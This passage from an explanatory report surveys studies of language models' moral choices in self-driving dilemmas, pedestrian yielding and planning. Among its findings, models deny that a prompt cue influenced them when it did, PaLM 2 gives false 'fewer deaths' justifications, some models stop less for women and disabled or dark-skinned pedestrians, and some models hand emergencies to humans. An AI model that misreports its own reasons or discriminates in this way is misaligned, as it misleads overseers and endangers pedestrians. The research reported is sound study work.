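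Vida and colleagues suspect that the prompt explains the difference from Takemoto's results. Takemoto had asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", while they told the model that it was a self-driving car and had to type 1 or 2. A simpler explanation may be that the model took the number to mean the group to save, while the researchers took it to mean the outcome to bring about. That would reverse every preference, and several of Llama's strongest preferences did come out reversed. They ran no test that could settle which explanation is right. Either way, an engineer who connects a language model to a car also has to write a prompt, and could make the same mistake.

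Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages and presented each with its two options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. They measured how far 19 models were from people on six factors, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2.45. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, came within 0.6. The closest, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. The match with people was no closer in widely spoken languages than in rare ones, so the differences between languages don't simply reflect how much text the model had learned from.

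Jin and colleagues also reworded each dilemma five ways for two of the models. These models gave the same answer to at least four of the five versions in 75.9 per cent of cases, compared with the 37.5 per cent expected from coin tosses. In the remaining cases, about one in four, the answer varied more with the phrasing.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small edits to the text have little effect on whom a model blames, but changing the point of view or asking for the explanation before the verdict has a larger effect. Engineers of driving models such as GridDriver also have to choose whether the explanation comes first. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o chose to divert the trolley about 48 per cent of the time under one wording and almost always under two others. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem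 before they answer, diverted it under every wording.

Giving a language model a persona can also change its choices. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave three models 14 personas, such as "a very religious person", and presented them with 10,000 dilemmas. Political personas had the largest effect on GPT-4o. With a progressive persona, it switched from favouring people of high status to favouring those of low status. None of the matching groups of human respondents reversed any preference.

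In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.2, which of two groups of people to save, with no car involved. They added short cues to the question, such as a statement that the user would prefer to save the young. The cues shifted the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, while repeating the question shifted them by about 1 point. Reasoning made the models less sensitive to a user's wishes but more sensitive to worked examples in the prompt.

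A manufacturer can fix the model version, language and prompt, test the model on thousands of dilemmas, and then forecast its answers to similar ones fairly well, at least where it nearly always makes the same choice. The forecast applies only until the next model update. It may also fail if passengers can talk to the car, because a passenger who mentions being late for a flight adds information that could affect the model's choice.

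### Reasons that don't fit the choice

When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to justify its choices, the model often wrote "Because this will result in the death of fewer people". It gave this reason even when the two groups were the same size or when it had chosen to kill the larger one. Counting the people in each group shows that the explanation is wrong in these cases, but most moral reasons can't be checked by counting.

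Other models' reasons vary with the case. Across more than 600 trolley problems, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that advanced models tended to cite duties when the two sides were balanced and outcomes when they were unequal. That might be sensible, since counting lives can't settle a choice when there is one person on each side. It could also mean that a model picks whichever argument supports an answer it has already chosen. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) reports that models' choices in specific scenarios depart from the general principles they state.

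Blandfort and colleagues more directly compared what models said had influenced their choices with what actually had. Some cues backfired, and urging a model to save one group made it choose the other more often. The researchers then asked the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it, and whether that had worked. In 78 per cent of these cases, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. A passenger or a court that relied on the model's account in such a case would be wrong about the cause.

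Engineers could look inside the network instead, as Motional did with its planner. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) trains a small network on the Moral Machine data. The network reaches 77 per cent accuracy, and the researchers could trace its biases to distinct stages of the computation. A large language model is much harder to study. Researchers typically switch off one component and check whether the model's verdict on a theft changes from "wrong" to "justified". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) notes that a component that affects the verdict might respond to moral content, to norms of any kind, including etiquette and prudence, or merely to the word "morally". It uses control questions to distinguish these possibilities in 14 open models.

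That distinction would matter in a car. Overtaking on a blind bend is imprudent, and it is also wrong because it endangers anyone coming the other way. If engineers adjusted a component that they believed responded only to moral norms, but it responded to norms in general, they might change how cautiously the car drives everywhere.

### Who gets to cross the road

Language models can also make everyday choices about pedestrians. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a car should stop for someone who wants to cross. Human drivers are known to be biased when they make this choice. An American field study cited in the paper found that Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer than white pedestrians for a driver to yield.

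The researchers turned photographs from driving datasets into 3,157 written scenes, then added one detail about the pedestrian and kept everything else the same to isolate its effect. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 stopped for almost everyone. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 stopped 92 per cent of the time when the text didn't mention gender, 61 per cent when it described the pedestrian as female, and only 10 per cent when it described the pedestrian as paralysed. Perhaps the model treated "paralysed" as a sign that the person wouldn't step into the road, but that can't explain why it also stopped less often for pedestrians described as nonspeaking.

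When testing models that take in pictures, Yoldas and colleagues couldn't change one detail and keep the rest of the scene the same, so they had each model guess the pedestrian's characteristics. They then compared its decisions across scenes where it had also judged that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car needed to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 per cent of the people it took to be fair-skinned and for none of those it took to be dark-skinned. The photographs may account for some of this difference, since poor light could affect both the guess and the decision.

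The low overall stopping rates are at least as worrying. In scenes where a model had just judged that stopping was necessary, its typical stopping rate was between 1 and 30 per cent, depending on the model. An engineer could not predict from a model's judgement whether it would then choose to stop.

The crash dilemmas also wouldn't have helped much in predicting when the car yields to pedestrians. GPT-4o spared the younger group in roughly six dilemmas out of ten, but at crossings it yielded to nearly every pedestrian, however the text described them. Somebody has to die in a dilemma, so even a slight preference decides who, whereas a car at a crossing can stop for everyone.

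Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal details before the model decides, because models tended to stop more often without them. This is fairly simple when the scene is described in text, but harder with camera images, where engineers would have to hide a pedestrian's age and sex while keeping the pedestrian visible.

### Do trolley cases matter?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that trolley cases are a poor guide to the ethics of self-driving cars. They assume that a crash is unavoidable but that the car has enough control to choose its victim, and these assumptions are hard to reconcile. The cases suit software that applies moral rules from the top down, which is not how a learned system works. They also focus on one person's moral judgment, when a society whose members disagree needs a political decision. Himmelreich preferred to study mundane situations, such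 as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view. Each driver handles that in their own way, but a manufacturer sets one policy for every car it sells.

Geoff Keeling replied in 2020 that trolley cases can be useful even if they never happen. They leave out the details of real traffic so that people can work out whether one factor, such as the number of lives, matters morally. Engineers can then use the conclusion when they decide how to distribute smaller risks. Awad and colleagues instead argue that society needs to agree in advance on how a car should resolve such cases, even if they are extremely rare.

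Keeling's reply is persuasive about moral reasoning by people, but it gives much less support to testing language models with trolley cases. A person who concludes that the number of people at risk matters can apply that conclusion to a cyclist on a country road. Engineers have little reason to expect the same of a model that reverses its answer when the prompt changes, and the results for GPT-4o suggest that its leanings in dilemmas don't carry over to crossings.

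Another common objection, that real cars don't sort people by age or status, is less true of a system that describes scenes in words. It was true of Uber's software, which used labels such as "pedestrian" and "bicycle". But when Yoldas and colleagues asked a model to describe 3,346 street scenes and told it to refer to pedestrians only by that word, it still mentioned their gender 258 times. A planner that reads such descriptions receives this information even if nobody intended it to.

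*Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models, when allowed to pass a Moral Machine dilemma to a human, did so between 68 and 100 per cent of the time. That policy is sensible in an office, but in a car it would leave a person to handle the emergency, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

### From an answer to a steering angle

An answer in text does not show how a car would steer. The models in the dilemma studies chose between two written cases and did not control a vehicle. A driving model also has to produce a path, which may not match what the model writes, as sometimes happened with Alpamayo. Training on driving may also change a model's moral answers, as it seems to have changed Alpamayo's answers about causes.

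Advice about everyday manoeuvres is a little closer to driving than answers to crash dilemmas. *CARE Drive* (2026) found that a vision-language model's advice on overtaking changed with safety considerations but not with how long the car had been delayed. A separate planner would still have to carry out the advice.

A learned planner may not be meaningfully choosing between victims in the last second before a crash. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner trained only on successful drives. It had no examples of imminent collisions, so it drove on as if the road were normal, and in many simulated crashes it kept accelerating after the impact.

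Planners that predict the consequences of each path have a related weakness. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested driving world models on 100 recorded crashes by having them continue each scene from between 2 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Existing models tended to predict a harmless ending instead of the crash. A car can't weigh a child against a pensioner if it predicts that both options are harmless, whatever its language model would have answered in the survey.
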